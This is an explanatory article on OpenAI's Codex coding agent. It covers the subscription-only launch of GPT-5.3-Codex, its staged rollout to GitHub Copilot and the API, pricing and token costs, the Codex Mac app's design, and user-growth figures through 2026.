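# The Codex-only launch of GPT-5.3-Codex and the Codex Mac app

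## What Codex is and the two ways OpenAI sells its models

On 2 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a Mac app for Codex, its coding agent. On 5 February it released a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, only inside Codex and only to people with paid ChatGPT plans. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through a paid interface called the API. OpenAI did not add GPT-5.3-Codex to the API until 24 February, according to its *Changelog*.

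A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix this bug", and carries it out in the files of a software project. OpenAI has used the name Codex for more than one thing. In 2021 Codex was a model that turned plain language into code. It powered the original GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, and OpenAI offered it to outside developers through the API (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI*, 2025). Since the spring of 2025 Codex has been a coding agent, which people use through a desktop app, a command-line tool, an extension for code editors or the web. OpenAI also uses the name for the models it trains for the agent, including GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison cautioned readers that the models and the tools are different things.

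### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text. Companies measure and price model use in tokens.

A model cannot open a file or start a program on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies files, tools and instructions and carries out actions based on the model's output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains how the two work together in Codex. The harness adds the user's request to a prompt that already contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the folder the user is working in. It then sends the prompt to the model,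 which returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again, repeating this process until the model returns a message.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a request to "fix the bug in the auth module", the part of a program that handles logins. The agent might read several files, run the project's tests to see which ones fail, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error that an automatic checker found, and run the tests once more. Each step takes at least one pass through the loop. The model decides what to do next, and the harness executes it, collects the output and manages permissions. By default, for example, Codex can edit files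 only in the folder or branch where it is working, and it must ask the user before running a command that needs network access.

OpenAI trains its Codex models for this kind of work. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI trained two of its earlier Codex models, codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex, on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. One aim was for the models to keep running tests until the code passed.

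The loop uses a lot of tokens because Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, including whatever the last tool returned. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one. When a conversation gets too long, Codex also replaces it with a shorter stand-in and continues from there. Even so, a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, which use tokens that cost money.

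### Subscription and API

OpenAI sells its models in two ways. One is by subscription, where a customer signs in to OpenAI's own product with a ChatGPT account and pays a monthly fee for a usage allowance. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the Plus plan at $20 a month and the Pro plan at $100 and up. Plus subscribers working on their own machines could send GPT-5.3-Codex 30 to 150 messages in any five hours. The range is wide because a long task in a large project uses far more of the allowance than a small script. Subscribers on either plan who run out can buy credits.

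An API customer gets a key, a secret string of characters sent with each request to identify the account to bill. There is no monthly allowance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's entry in the API documentation, lists prices of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal input rate. The customer may be one programmer with a script or a company whose product serves thousands of people who never deal with OpenAI.

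Suppose a programmer on the Plus plan opens the Codex app and types the request about the login bug. OpenAI's harness runs on the programmer's computer and calls the model on OpenAI's servers. (On the web version, the harness also runs in OpenAI's cloud, in a sealed-off environment with a copy of the code.) When the programmer signed in, their browser gave Codex a credential from their ChatGPT account, so OpenAI can connect every request in the loop to that account. The fix uses some of their five-hour allowance but costs nothing beyond the subscription they have already paid for.

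The same programmer could instead type the same request into another company's code editor, which has its own agent built on OpenAI's API. That company wrote the harness, chose the instructions and tools, and decides whether the loop runs on its servers or on the programmer's machine. The requests reach OpenAI under the company's key, so OpenAI receives the text of each prompt and knows which company to charge, but doesn't know who the programmer is. The company can attach a safety identifier, a label that lets OpenAI tell one end user from another. OpenAI bills the company by the token, and the programmer pays the company on whatever terms the two have agreed.

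Suppose the fix takes ten calls to the model. To use invented token counts, the first prompt is 20,000 tokens long, and each call adds 5,000 tokens to the next prompt, including 1,000 that the model produced. Over the ten calls the model takes in 425,000 tokens and puts out 10,000, which costs about 88 cents at OpenAI's prices without caching. With perfect caching, only 65,000 of the input tokens are new, and the total drops to about 32 cents. The editor company owes something like this every time one of its users asks for a fix, so its costs rise with use, while the subscriber's costs stay flat until the allowance is gone.

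The two routes overlap only when a developer signs in to Codex itself with an API key. OpenAI's *Authentication* explains this option, and OpenAI recommends it for automated jobs. The developer then uses OpenAI's harness but pays by the token, under the API account's data-handling rules. Developers who choose this give up the cloud features and get what OpenAI calls "delayed access to new models". Early access to a new model therefore depends on how someone signs in, even within OpenAI's own software.

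OpenAI shares the harness much more freely than the models. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so anyone can read and copy the code. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), it also works with other makers' models if they accept requests in the same format. A rival could have studied or reused the harness at any time in February 2026.

### From the first Codex tool to GPT-5.3-Codex

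OpenAI released the command-line tool first, on 16 April 2025, alongside two general models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) described the tool as "a new experiment". It ran in a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, and worked on files on the user's own computer. On 16 May, OpenAI launched a cloud agent that worked on several tasks at once, each in its own environment on OpenAI's servers. Each task typically took between one and 30 minutes. The agent used codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for software engineering. From the same day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), users of the command-line tool could also sign in with ChatGPT, though at that stage the login only set up an API key for them.

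By September Codex had come to centre on the ChatGPT account. One login connected its terminal, editor, web and phone versions, and the paid ChatGPT plans included it (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). That announcement, on 15 September, also introduced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for agentic coding, in which the model acts through tools over many steps. On 6 October OpenAI announced the end of the trial period and added a kit for building the agent into other software (*Codex is now generally available*, 2025). It released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025) and GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December. Willison noted in December that some of these models had come to Codex before the API, and GPT-5.2-Codex did too, reaching the API on 14 January 2026.

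OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex seven weeks after its predecessor. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company presented it as a single model with the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex and the general reasoning of GPT-5.2, running 25% faster. It was also the first model OpenAI rated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the model was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that its staff had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results.

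Most of GPT-5.3-Codex's measured improvement at launch was in operating a computer, and very little was in writing code changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests an agent on tasks in a real terminal, such as compiling code or setting up a server, it scored 77.3%, against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model receives a project's code and has to write a change that solves a realistic engineering problem, it scored 56.8%, against 56.4%. The largest gain was on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday work on a visual desktop, where the score rose from 38.2% to 64.7%; people score about 72%. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.4, on 5 March 2026.

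OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex only by subscription for the model's first weeks. This was a product-gated release, in which the maker offers a model only inside its own product, with no API access. A programmer on the Plus plan could use the new model from the first day in the app, the terminal, the editor extension or the browser. A company with its own code editor could not buy access by the token, because OpenAI had not yet published a price, and developers who ran Codex with an API key also had to wait. OpenAI's announcement included one sentence about the reason for the delay and how long it would last: "We are working to safely enable API access soon."

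## Who could use GPT-5.3-Codex, and when

On 5 February 2026, anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex in every version of Codex, which OpenAI listed as "the app, CLI, IDE extension and web". The CLI is the command-line tool, and the IDE extension is the add-on for code editors. For people who used its models any other way, OpenAI promised only to "safely enable API access soon" and gave no date. It didn't explain "safely", but the word probably referred to the model's High rating for cybersecurity, which chief executive Sam Altman pointed out on X (Fortune, 2026).

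Although GPT-5.3-Codex launched only in Codex, nobody needed the Codex desktop app to use it. The app and the model came out three days apart, and people often mention them together. The app ran only on Macs until 4 March, but programmers on Windows or Linux could use the model from the first day in a terminal, a code editor or a browser.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex only for Codex, so subscribers could not find it in the model menu of an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. One Plus subscriber, unaware of this, asked on OpenAI's developer forum why the model was missing from their menu and whether the company was rolling it out gradually.

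It is less clear whether people on the Free and Go plans could use the new model. OpenAI had opened Codex to both groups for a limited time that month, but the model's announcement mentions neither plan by name. The phrase "paid ChatGPT plans" rules out Free users. Taken literally, it includes Go subscribers, since Go is a paid plan, though cheaper than Plus. But OpenAI was treating their access to Codex as a temporary extra and may not have had them in mind.

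OpenAI warned that even eligible subscribers' requests might go to the less capable GPT-5.2 if its systems flagged those requests as a cyber risk.

### How the sign-in enforced the limit

On 5 February, people could use GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line tool with a ChatGPT login but not with an API key.

OpenAI had used this arrangement for the previous model. According to its *Codex changelog* (2026), in December OpenAI made GPT-5.2-Codex the default in the command-line tool and the editor extension "for users who are signed in with ChatGPT", and promised API access later. The January entry announced access both through the API and for people who sign in to Codex with an API key. People using a key had to wait for the API release because their Codex sessions count as API use.

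Judging from how the software works, OpenAI's servers, rather than the model menu in Codex, must have controlled access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex sends the servers a model name and a credential, and they check whether that credential gives access to that model. Users can bypass the menu by typing a model's name after a command or writing it in a settings file. The command-line tool is also open source, so a determined user could have changed the menu or easily removed any other check on their own machine.

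People who used Codex with an API key still had GPT-5.2-Codex, which had been their default since version 0.81.0 of the command-line tool in January. On 3 February OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex now ran about 40% faster for API customers, with no change to the models. API-key users could also pick an older OpenAI model or connect Codex to another company's model.

Individual developers could easily avoid the wait for API access by buying a ChatGPT plan, signing out of Codex and signing in again with the new account. This was less useful for automated jobs, for which OpenAI recommends an API key, and it didn't help companies that wanted to build GPT-5.3-Codex into their own products.

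### GitHub Copilot on 9 February

GPT-5.3-Codex was available only in Codex for its first four days. On 9 February GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, began adding the model to Copilot, its AI programming assistant. Subscribers to Copilot Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise could choose it in the Visual Studio Code editor, GitHub's phone apps, Copilot's command-line tool and the Copilot coding agent. GitHub did not include the free plan. It said the rollout would be gradual, and on the Business and Enterprise plans an administrator first had to switch on a policy that allowed the model.

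From then on, people could use GPT-5.3-Codex in another company's software, signing in with that company instead of OpenAI. The API was still closed to everyone without a special arrangement. OpenAI reportedly described this stage as a "phased release" to a small number of API customers, which would explain why Copilot had the model when ordinary developers with API keys did not.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, was probably another of these early customers, though the date of its access is less certain than GitHub's. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3 Codex is now available in Cursor!*, the company called the model "noticeably faster than 5.2" and said many of its engineers now preferred it. In Cursor too, business subscribers could find the model missing, because some companies restrict which models their staff may use.

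GitHub began its rollout on 9 February, the same day it had two outages. GitHub (2026), its report on that month's outages, dates them from 16:12 to 17:39 and from 18:53 to 20:09 UTC. For about two hours and 43 minutes in all, users saw errors when they loaded pages, pushed code or used Copilot. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, later traced the failure to an overloaded database that handles logins and also stored users' settings, including which models they were allowed to use. On 7 February, to get a different new model to customers quickly, GitHub had shortened the life of its temporary copies of those settings from 12 hours to two, which meant rewriting them far more often. Low weekend traffic hid the problem. On Monday, the database could not keep up with the normal peak in traffic combined with a surge of requests from two popular applications and "another new model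 release".

Fedorov did not name the second model. The date fits GPT-5.3-Codex, and so does the mechanism, since adding a model to Copilot changes the settings GitHub keeps for each user. The second model was at most one of several causes.

A delay in applying changes to Copilot policies may have held up GPT-5.3-Codex for some businesses. *Copilot Policy Propagation Delays* (2026), from the outage tracker IsDown, records that the fault began on 9 February and lasted about 17 hours. An administrator who switched on the model that afternoon might have waited until the next morning for the change to reach the company's programmers.

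GitHub may also have cut the rollout back. Neowin's *GitHub Copilot adds GPT-5.3-Codex with 25% faster performance for agentic tasks*, published around the time of the announcement, lists github.com among the places where Copilot users could choose the model. The current version of GitHub's own post does not. On 25 February GitHub announced the model as new to Copilot Chat on github.com and in Visual Studio. The simplest explanation is that GitHub planned to include the website on 9 February and delayed it for about two weeks. Neither of GitHub's accounts of the outages mentions a pause, so the reason for the delay remains a guess.

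### Codex-Spark on 12 February

A week after the main launch, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller and much faster version of the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, fast enough for a programmer to watch an edit appear and interrupt it. It makes small, targeted changes and does not run tests unless the user asks. It works only with text and can take in 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 400,000 for the full model.

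OpenAI limited Codex-Spark more tightly than GPT-5.3-Codex. Subscribers needed Pro, the most expensive individual plan, and could use the model only in the Codex app, the command-line tool and the Visual Studio Code extension. OpenAI also gave API access to "a small set of design partners", companies that would try the model in their products and report back.

OpenAI did give a practical reason for restricting Codex-Spark. The model runs on special chips from the hardware company Cerebras, and OpenAI said the two companies were still building up data-centre capacity. It set separate usage limits and warned of queues at busy times. Cyber risk can't explain the restriction, because OpenAI had concluded that Codex-Spark had no plausible chance of reaching its High threshold in cybersecurity. So within one week OpenAI was holding back two related models from the general API, at least one of them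 because of limited capacity.

The design partners got early access to Codex-Spark, not to GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different and more capable model. OpenAI said it would widen access to Codex-Spark "over the coming weeks". In May, OpenAI's *Codex Models* still listed Codex-Spark as a research preview for Pro subscribers, without general API access.

### The API on 24 February

OpenAI opened GPT-5.3-Codex to API customers on 24 February, 19 days after the launch, at the same price per token as GPT-5.2-Codex. Going by what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex in January, people who signed in to Codex with an API key probably got the new model at the same time.

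The release covered the Responses API but not Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for sending requests to a language model. OpenAI released many of its general models, such as GPT-5.4 in March, in both. A company whose software still relied on Chat Completions therefore had to rewrite some of it before that software could use GPT-5.3-Codex.

API customers got a model that accepts text and images and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. They could choose from four levels of reasoning, from low to extra high. OpenAI does not offer the model on the API's free tier. According to the documentation, the lowest paid tier allows up to 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. The hypothetical ten-call bug fix in the previous section used 435,000 tokens, so a small company on that tier could run about one such job a minute. The highest tier allows 40 million tokens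 a minute, enough for about 90 such jobs.

Microsoft joined OpenAI in selling developers access to GPT-5.3-Codex, Neowin reported in the last days of February in *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Foundry is Microsoft's service for offering AI models to businesses on its cloud. The software company Vercel announced in *GPT 5.3 Codex is now on AI Gateway* that it had also added the model to its AI Gateway, which passes developers' requests on to models from many makers.

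The table gives the dated steps for the full model and for Codex-Spark.

| Date in 2026 | Days after launch | What opened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 0 | GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex app, command-line tool, editor extension and web version | People signed in with a paid ChatGPT plan |
| 9 February | 4 | GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub Copilot | Copilot Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise subscribers, in stages |
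| 12 February | 7 | Codex-Spark, the smaller model | ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few API design partners |
| 24 February | 19 | GPT-5.3-Codex in the Responses API | Paying API customers |
| 24–28 February | 19–23 | GPT-5.3-Codex in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's Foundry customers |
| 25 February | 20 | GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot Chat on github.com and in Visual Studio | The same four Copilot plans |

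Full exclusivity thus lasted four days, and the wait for general API access lasted 19. A programmer who already paid for Copilot could use the model within the first week without buying anything from OpenAI. A start-up with its own coding product and no special arrangement had to wait 19 days, and from 9 February it was competing with at least one product from outside OpenAI that already had the model.

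### The model's later life

On 5 March, nine days after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which had the older model's coding abilities built in. GPT-5.3-Codex still remained in use for a long time afterward, mostly at GitHub.

On 18 March GitHub (2026) made GPT-5.3-Codex the first Copilot model with long-term support. It promised Business and Enterprise customers that they could keep using the model until 4 February 2027, a year from its launch. Large companies often review a new model for security and safety before using it, which may hardly be worth doing if the model disappears after a few months. To support its choice, GitHub cited a "significantly high code survival rate" among enterprise customers, meaning roughly that programmers kept a large share of the code the model wrote, but it gave no figure.

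GPT-5.3-Codex replaced GPT-4.1 as the base model for the same two plans on 17 May, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). The base model is the one an organisation gets if it has not yet approved any others. In February an administrator had to switch GPT-5.3-Codex on, but by May GitHub was switching it on for every organisation on those plans.

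Individual users had no such guarantee. On 27 April GitHub removed GPT-5.3-Codex from the model picker in its student plan, though Copilot could still select it automatically, according to GitHub's *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026). GitHub called this one of several temporary measures to keep the service reliable while it prepared to charge by usage.

Subscribers could use GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex for about four months. In May, OpenAI still offered it in the app, the command-line tool, the editor extension and the cloud version, which did not yet have newer models, including GPT-5.5. Around 2 June, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT. In a thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum, users who preferred the model or found its successors more expensive to run learned that they could get it back by signing out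 and signing in again with an API key.

When GPT-5.3-Codex launched on 5 February, using it in Codex required a ChatGPT plan, and an API key did not give access. Since June, only an API key has worked, and the model's remaining Codex users pay for every token. On 5 June, the same week as the change, GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) recommended GPT-5.3-Codex to Copilot users as the replacement for GPT-5.2-Codex.

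API customers can still use GPT-5.3-Codex in December 2026, but OpenAI announced on 1 October that it will shut the model down on 1 April 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Sol as the replacement. The six months' notice is twice OpenAI's minimum for Codex models. The shutdown comes eight weeks after GitHub's guarantee to its business customers ends.

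## The Codex Mac app and its million downloads

OpenAI released the Codex app for the Mac on 2 February, three days before GPT-5.3-Codex. On launch day, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.2-Codex for programming in the app and GPT-5.2 for analysis and writing, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI launches Codex app* (2026). The app used the same agent people already used in the terminal. OpenAI called the app a "command center for agents", and most of its new features were for running several agents at once and checking their work.

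### A working session

Suppose the programmer with the login bug also wants a password-reset page and better documentation for the same software. In the app, they pick the folder that holds the code, which becomes a project, and start a thread, or conversation with one agent, for each job. A sidebar lists the threads by project, so the programmer can have three agents working and check on each one.

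Three agents editing the same files would soon interfere with each other. For example, one might rewrite a file while another was testing it. The app prevents this with worktrees, a feature of Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. A worktree is a separate copy of the project's files in its own folder, linked to the same recorded history. Each agent works in its own worktree, and its changes don't reach the programmer's files until the programmer brings them in. Anyone comfortable with Git can set up worktrees by hand and run an agent from the terminal in each one, but the app does this for them. If two agents change the same lines in different ways, someone still has to choose between the versions when the copies are merged.

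As in the command-line tool, the agents' commands run in a sandbox, a set of operating system restrictions that limit access to files and the network. Agents can search the web, but the search uses stored results instead of the live web. The agent building the reset page has to ask permission before it downloads a software package. To avoid approving the same command repeatedly, a programmer can write a rule that allows it automatically.

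When an agent finishes, the app shows a diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. The programmer can comment on the diff and send the agent back to revise the work. The app has no editor, so even to change one word, the programmer must ask the agent or open the file in another program.

The user can then publish the fix with a skill, which is a bundle of instructions, scripts and other files that prepares Codex for one kind of task. OpenAI supplied a library of skills for tasks such as turning designs from the drawing program Figma into code, putting a website online or producing a spreadsheet. Users can also write their own. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the app at OpenAI, has one called "yeet", according to Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*. It saves a finished change, opens a request for colleagues to review it, and writes the request's title and summary.

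The programmer can also set up an automation, a prompt that the app runs on a schedule. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, has one that opens a random file several times a day and looks for bugs. Ambrosino has one that summarizes at nine every morning what the team added to the app the day before, and another that resolves conflicts between colleagues' changes every hour or two. Results collect in a queue for the user to review. In February, automations ran only while the computer was on, as Willison pointed out in *Introducing the Codex app* (2026). OpenAI said it was working on automations that would run in the cloud.

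The app picks up the history and settings of the command-line tool and the editor extension, so existing users could continue their projects. Skills made in the app also work in the other two. Willison, who had a few days' early access, described it as a good interface over what the command-line tool could already do, with skills and automations as the main additions. People who used a single agent for one task at a time had less reason to switch.

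OpenAI's showpiece at the launch was a racing game with eight maps, which Codex built using more than 7 million tokens and, in OpenAI's words, "just one initial user prompt". Further down the announcement, OpenAI explained that it had then kept prompting Codex with messages picked at random from a list of ten generic ones, such as an instruction to play the game, find missing features and add them. Nobody was steering the design after the first prompt, but Codex did not keep working for 7 million tokens from that prompt alone.

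### Leaving out the editor

Four people built the app, and they took their ideas more from chat programs than from code editors. Their doubts are covered in 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long history of Codex by Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the media company Every. Ambrosino argued against including an editor because people who can type code in a program will expect undo, search, shortcuts and everything else an editor has, and Codex would have been a poor editor. The agent had to be good enough that people stopped missing an editor.

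The team wrote the Codex app in VS Code, the editor it was supposed to replace. Alexander Embiricos, then the product lead for Codex, asked colleagues every day whether the app was their main tool yet, and at first they all said no. One complained about having to write a prompt to replace a single sentence. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a rival product with a full editor, and the team wondered whether it had made a serious mistake. Ambrosino also thought the models available that month were too weak for the app to launch, however good the interface.

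Ambrosino and Sottiaux told Every that they moved out of the terminal because it suits quick tasks but becomes limiting when several agents are running or when agents produce images and diagrams.

Every's staff tested the app before the launch. Shipper and Parrott published four of the testers' verdicts in *OpenAI's New Codex App Is Gold for Senior Engineers* (2026), and three of the four liked it a lot. Shipper had been doing 80% of his agent work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 20% in Codex, and now split it evenly. Naveen Naidu, who runs one of Every's products, had more or less stopped using the terminal. Andrey Galko, the engineering lead, liked being able to move tasks between the cloud and his own machine. The fourth tester, Kieran Klaassen, thought a graphical interface was a step backward because he already trusted Claude Code to work things out with little supervision,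 but he recommended the parallel threads to people who don't want to learn about worktrees.

The four colleagues work at a company that writes about AI tools and builds software with them, so they are not typical users. Their disagreement is still useful because it is about how much people want to watch an agent work. The app is largely for watching agents, which Klaassen wanted to do less.

Reviewers also differed on whom the app was for. Nolan expected it to broaden Codex's appeal beyond software engineers. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) praised the interface but judged that OpenAI had built the app for "hardcore engineering". Sottiaux told Every that users should be able to read code to get the most out of it, and that OpenAI planned to bring something similar to less technical people through ChatGPT. In Every's *Transcript* of an online session in April, Shipper said Codex had been "trash"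 three to six months earlier because it was designed for senior engineers. That period ended in late January, just before the app came out, so he wasn't necessarily taking back his review.

### Macs only, and built with Electron

OpenAI wanted to release the Mac and Windows apps together but ran out of time, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Embiricos said a solid sandbox took longer on Windows, which has "fewer OS-level primitives for it", meaning fewer built-in ways to isolate a program.

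The delay came from the sandbox, which depends on the operating system, so OpenAI had to write a new one. The delay looked odd because OpenAI had built the app with Electron, a framework that packages a web page with its own copy of a browser so that the same interface runs on any system. Willison reported that OpenAI chose Electron for this reason, but it made only the interface portable.

Electron was also the topic that programmers on the discussion site Hacker News debated at greatest length. Critics were baffled that a company with billions of dollars would ship a bundled browser instead of a native app, which is written for a particular system and would be smaller and use less memory. Others replied that OpenAI would have to design and build every feature three times if it had three separate interfaces, and that it was in a race where speed mattered more than polish. One critic countered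 that OpenAI sells a product meant to make programming far faster, so it of all companies should be able to build native apps. Several people said that most users neither notice nor care, and VS Code, itself an Electron program, is good evidence for that view.

OpenAI released the Windows version on 4 March, after more than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads* describes a new sandbox that gives agents their own restricted user accounts and limits which files they can reach. Agents can therefore work directly in PowerShell, the Windows command line, without a virtual machine or a Linux layer. OpenAI published the sandbox's code.

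### The first week's downloads

Altman reported that more than 200,000 people downloaded the app on the first day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Codex Gains Early Traction as OpenAI Pushes Agent-Led Coding*. By 4 February, he put the total at 500,000 (TBPN Digest, 2026). After a week, he posted on X that the app had passed a million downloads and that the number of Codex users had grown by over 60% that week, as quoted in eWeek's *1M Downloads Later, OpenAI Hints Codex’s Free Ride Won’t Last* (2026).

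About half of the million downloads therefore came before GPT-5.3-Codex. The pace was fastest at the beginning, with 200,000 downloads on the first day, roughly 150,000 a day until 4 February, and 100,000 to 125,000 a day for the rest of the week. These are averages of rounded totals, so a jump on 5 February might not show up in them. The new model may also have kept the pace from falling further.

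People had other reasons to download the app. From the first day, OpenAI opened Codex to ChatGPT's Free and Go users for a limited time, which Altman later said would be two months, and doubled the usage limits on the paid plans. Free users could try the app without paying, and subscribers could run several agents with less risk of reaching their limits. After the first week, Altman said Free and Go users would keep access when the offer ended, possibly with lower limits.

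OpenAI also advertised Codex during the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February. The 60-second advert ended with the line "You Can Just Build Things" and a reference to Codex. TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl* gives an average price of about $8 million for 30 seconds, so at that rate the airtime would be worth about $16 million. The advert also contained a clue. Under OpenAI's *You Can Just Build Things Promotion Terms*, the first 1,000 eligible viewers who used the clue to run a particular skill in Codex on a desktop computer could claim a box of merchandise. Sottiaux and Ambrosino told Every that their systems came under heavy load almost immediately.

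The advert went out shortly before 4 p.m. Pacific time on the seventh day, so it can account for only the last hours of the first week's downloads, or most of a day's if Altman counted into Monday. It probably led to more downloads in the second week than in the first.

### Downloads, users and customers

OpenAI published no weekly user count for the start of February, and estimates based on later statements disagree. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as when the app launched, which puts the launch figure at about 0.8 million. Axios first printed five times, which would have made it a million, and then corrected the story. But *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the early March figure of 1.6 million had more than tripled with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which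 would put the starting point at no more than about 0.53 million.

Growth of 60% adds roughly 0.5 million users to the higher starting point and 0.3 million to the lower one. Every reported that more than a million people were using Codex each week in mid-February. If that was the level after the 60% growth, the level before it was around 0.6 million. 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the same figure for the beginning of the year. However, Altman didn't specify weekly users. If he meant monthly users, the gain was about 0.6 million, since OpenAI had just over a million of them at the launch.

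So the million downloads coincided with an increase of 0.3 to 0.6 million users. Many of the other downloads must have come from existing Codex users who wanted the new interface and were already counted in the total. Other people may have installed the app on two Macs, never opened it, or tried it and given up.

The growth figure also includes people who never used the app. A student on the Free plan with a Windows laptop could start using Codex in a browser that week and count as a new user. The figure is also net of people who stopped using Codex. The share of downloaders who became regular users therefore can't be calculated from these numbers.

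A new Codex user was not necessarily a new paying customer. Free users pay nothing, and a Plus subscriber who tried Codex for the first time that week was already paying for ChatGPT, so OpenAI's income didn't change unless they bought credits or moved to a bigger plan. OpenAI has not published the number of Codex users who pay. In August, 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) noted that there was still no public data on how many users were turning into valuable business customers.

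It is even harder to connect the million downloads with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5.3-Codex out of the API, because developers could use the new model without downloading the app. OpenAI told Kahn that weekly users had more than tripled "with the release of the new model", but the app, the free access, the doubled limits and the Super Bowl advert all came in the same month.

OpenAI's own researchers were more careful in a later study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Its chart of user growth marks the Mac launch and the free access as a single event and doesn't mark GPT-5.3-Codex. A better model surely helped keep people who came for other reasons. Kahn also reported that the tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold, faster than the number of users, so the average user was giving it more work.

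### From 1.6 million to 40 million users

Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March and more than 5 million by 2 June, when OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) came out. About a fifth of them were office workers who weren't developers, a group that was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. OpenAI had been extending the app to suit them. By May, the official documentation, *Codex app*, listed a feature that let Codex operate other Mac programs and another that let users direct it from a phone.

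Five million users was still a small part of OpenAI's audience. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people active on personal ChatGPT plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans.

The same study gives some idea of how many people worked the way the app was meant to be used. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills. Running two tasks at once was much more common, with over 60% of users doing so at some point during the day, according to Axios. These figures cover every version of Codex, so some of these people were using the terminal rather than the app. Quentin Rousseau, the technology chief of the software company Rootly, told Axios that managing agents got more done but caused a kind of stress that kept people up at night.

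On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. In February Sottiaux had talked about bringing the Codex experience to ChatGPT. OpenAI did this by turning the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app, which, according to 机器之心, still has the Mac identifier "com.openai.codex".

The merger revived the argument about Electron, now among people who had never chosen Codex. In August a commenter on Hacker News complained that OpenAI had replaced a decent native ChatGPT app of around 100 megabytes with one of more than five gigabytes, and that a memory leak had then frozen the new app while it was working on three text files. Willison found 1.7 gigabytes of supporting files from the app in a single folder on his computer, including complete copies of two programming environments.

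The user count then reached 6 million on 12 July and 8 million within days, 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. But from July OpenAI counted Codex and ChatGPT Work together. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticised the new figures because OpenAI had not defined an active user or separated newcomers from people who had moved over from the old app or from ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI also marked each new million by resetting everyone's usage limits, which gave people a reason to use the products more.

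In August, Sottiaux announced 20 million users for Codex. CNBC obtained internal figures showing about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents combined, so he was probably using the broader count. At the company's developer conference in late September, the total was over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted | Source |
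|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 0.6 million | Codex | 虎嗅 |
| Mid-February | More than 1 million | Codex | Every |
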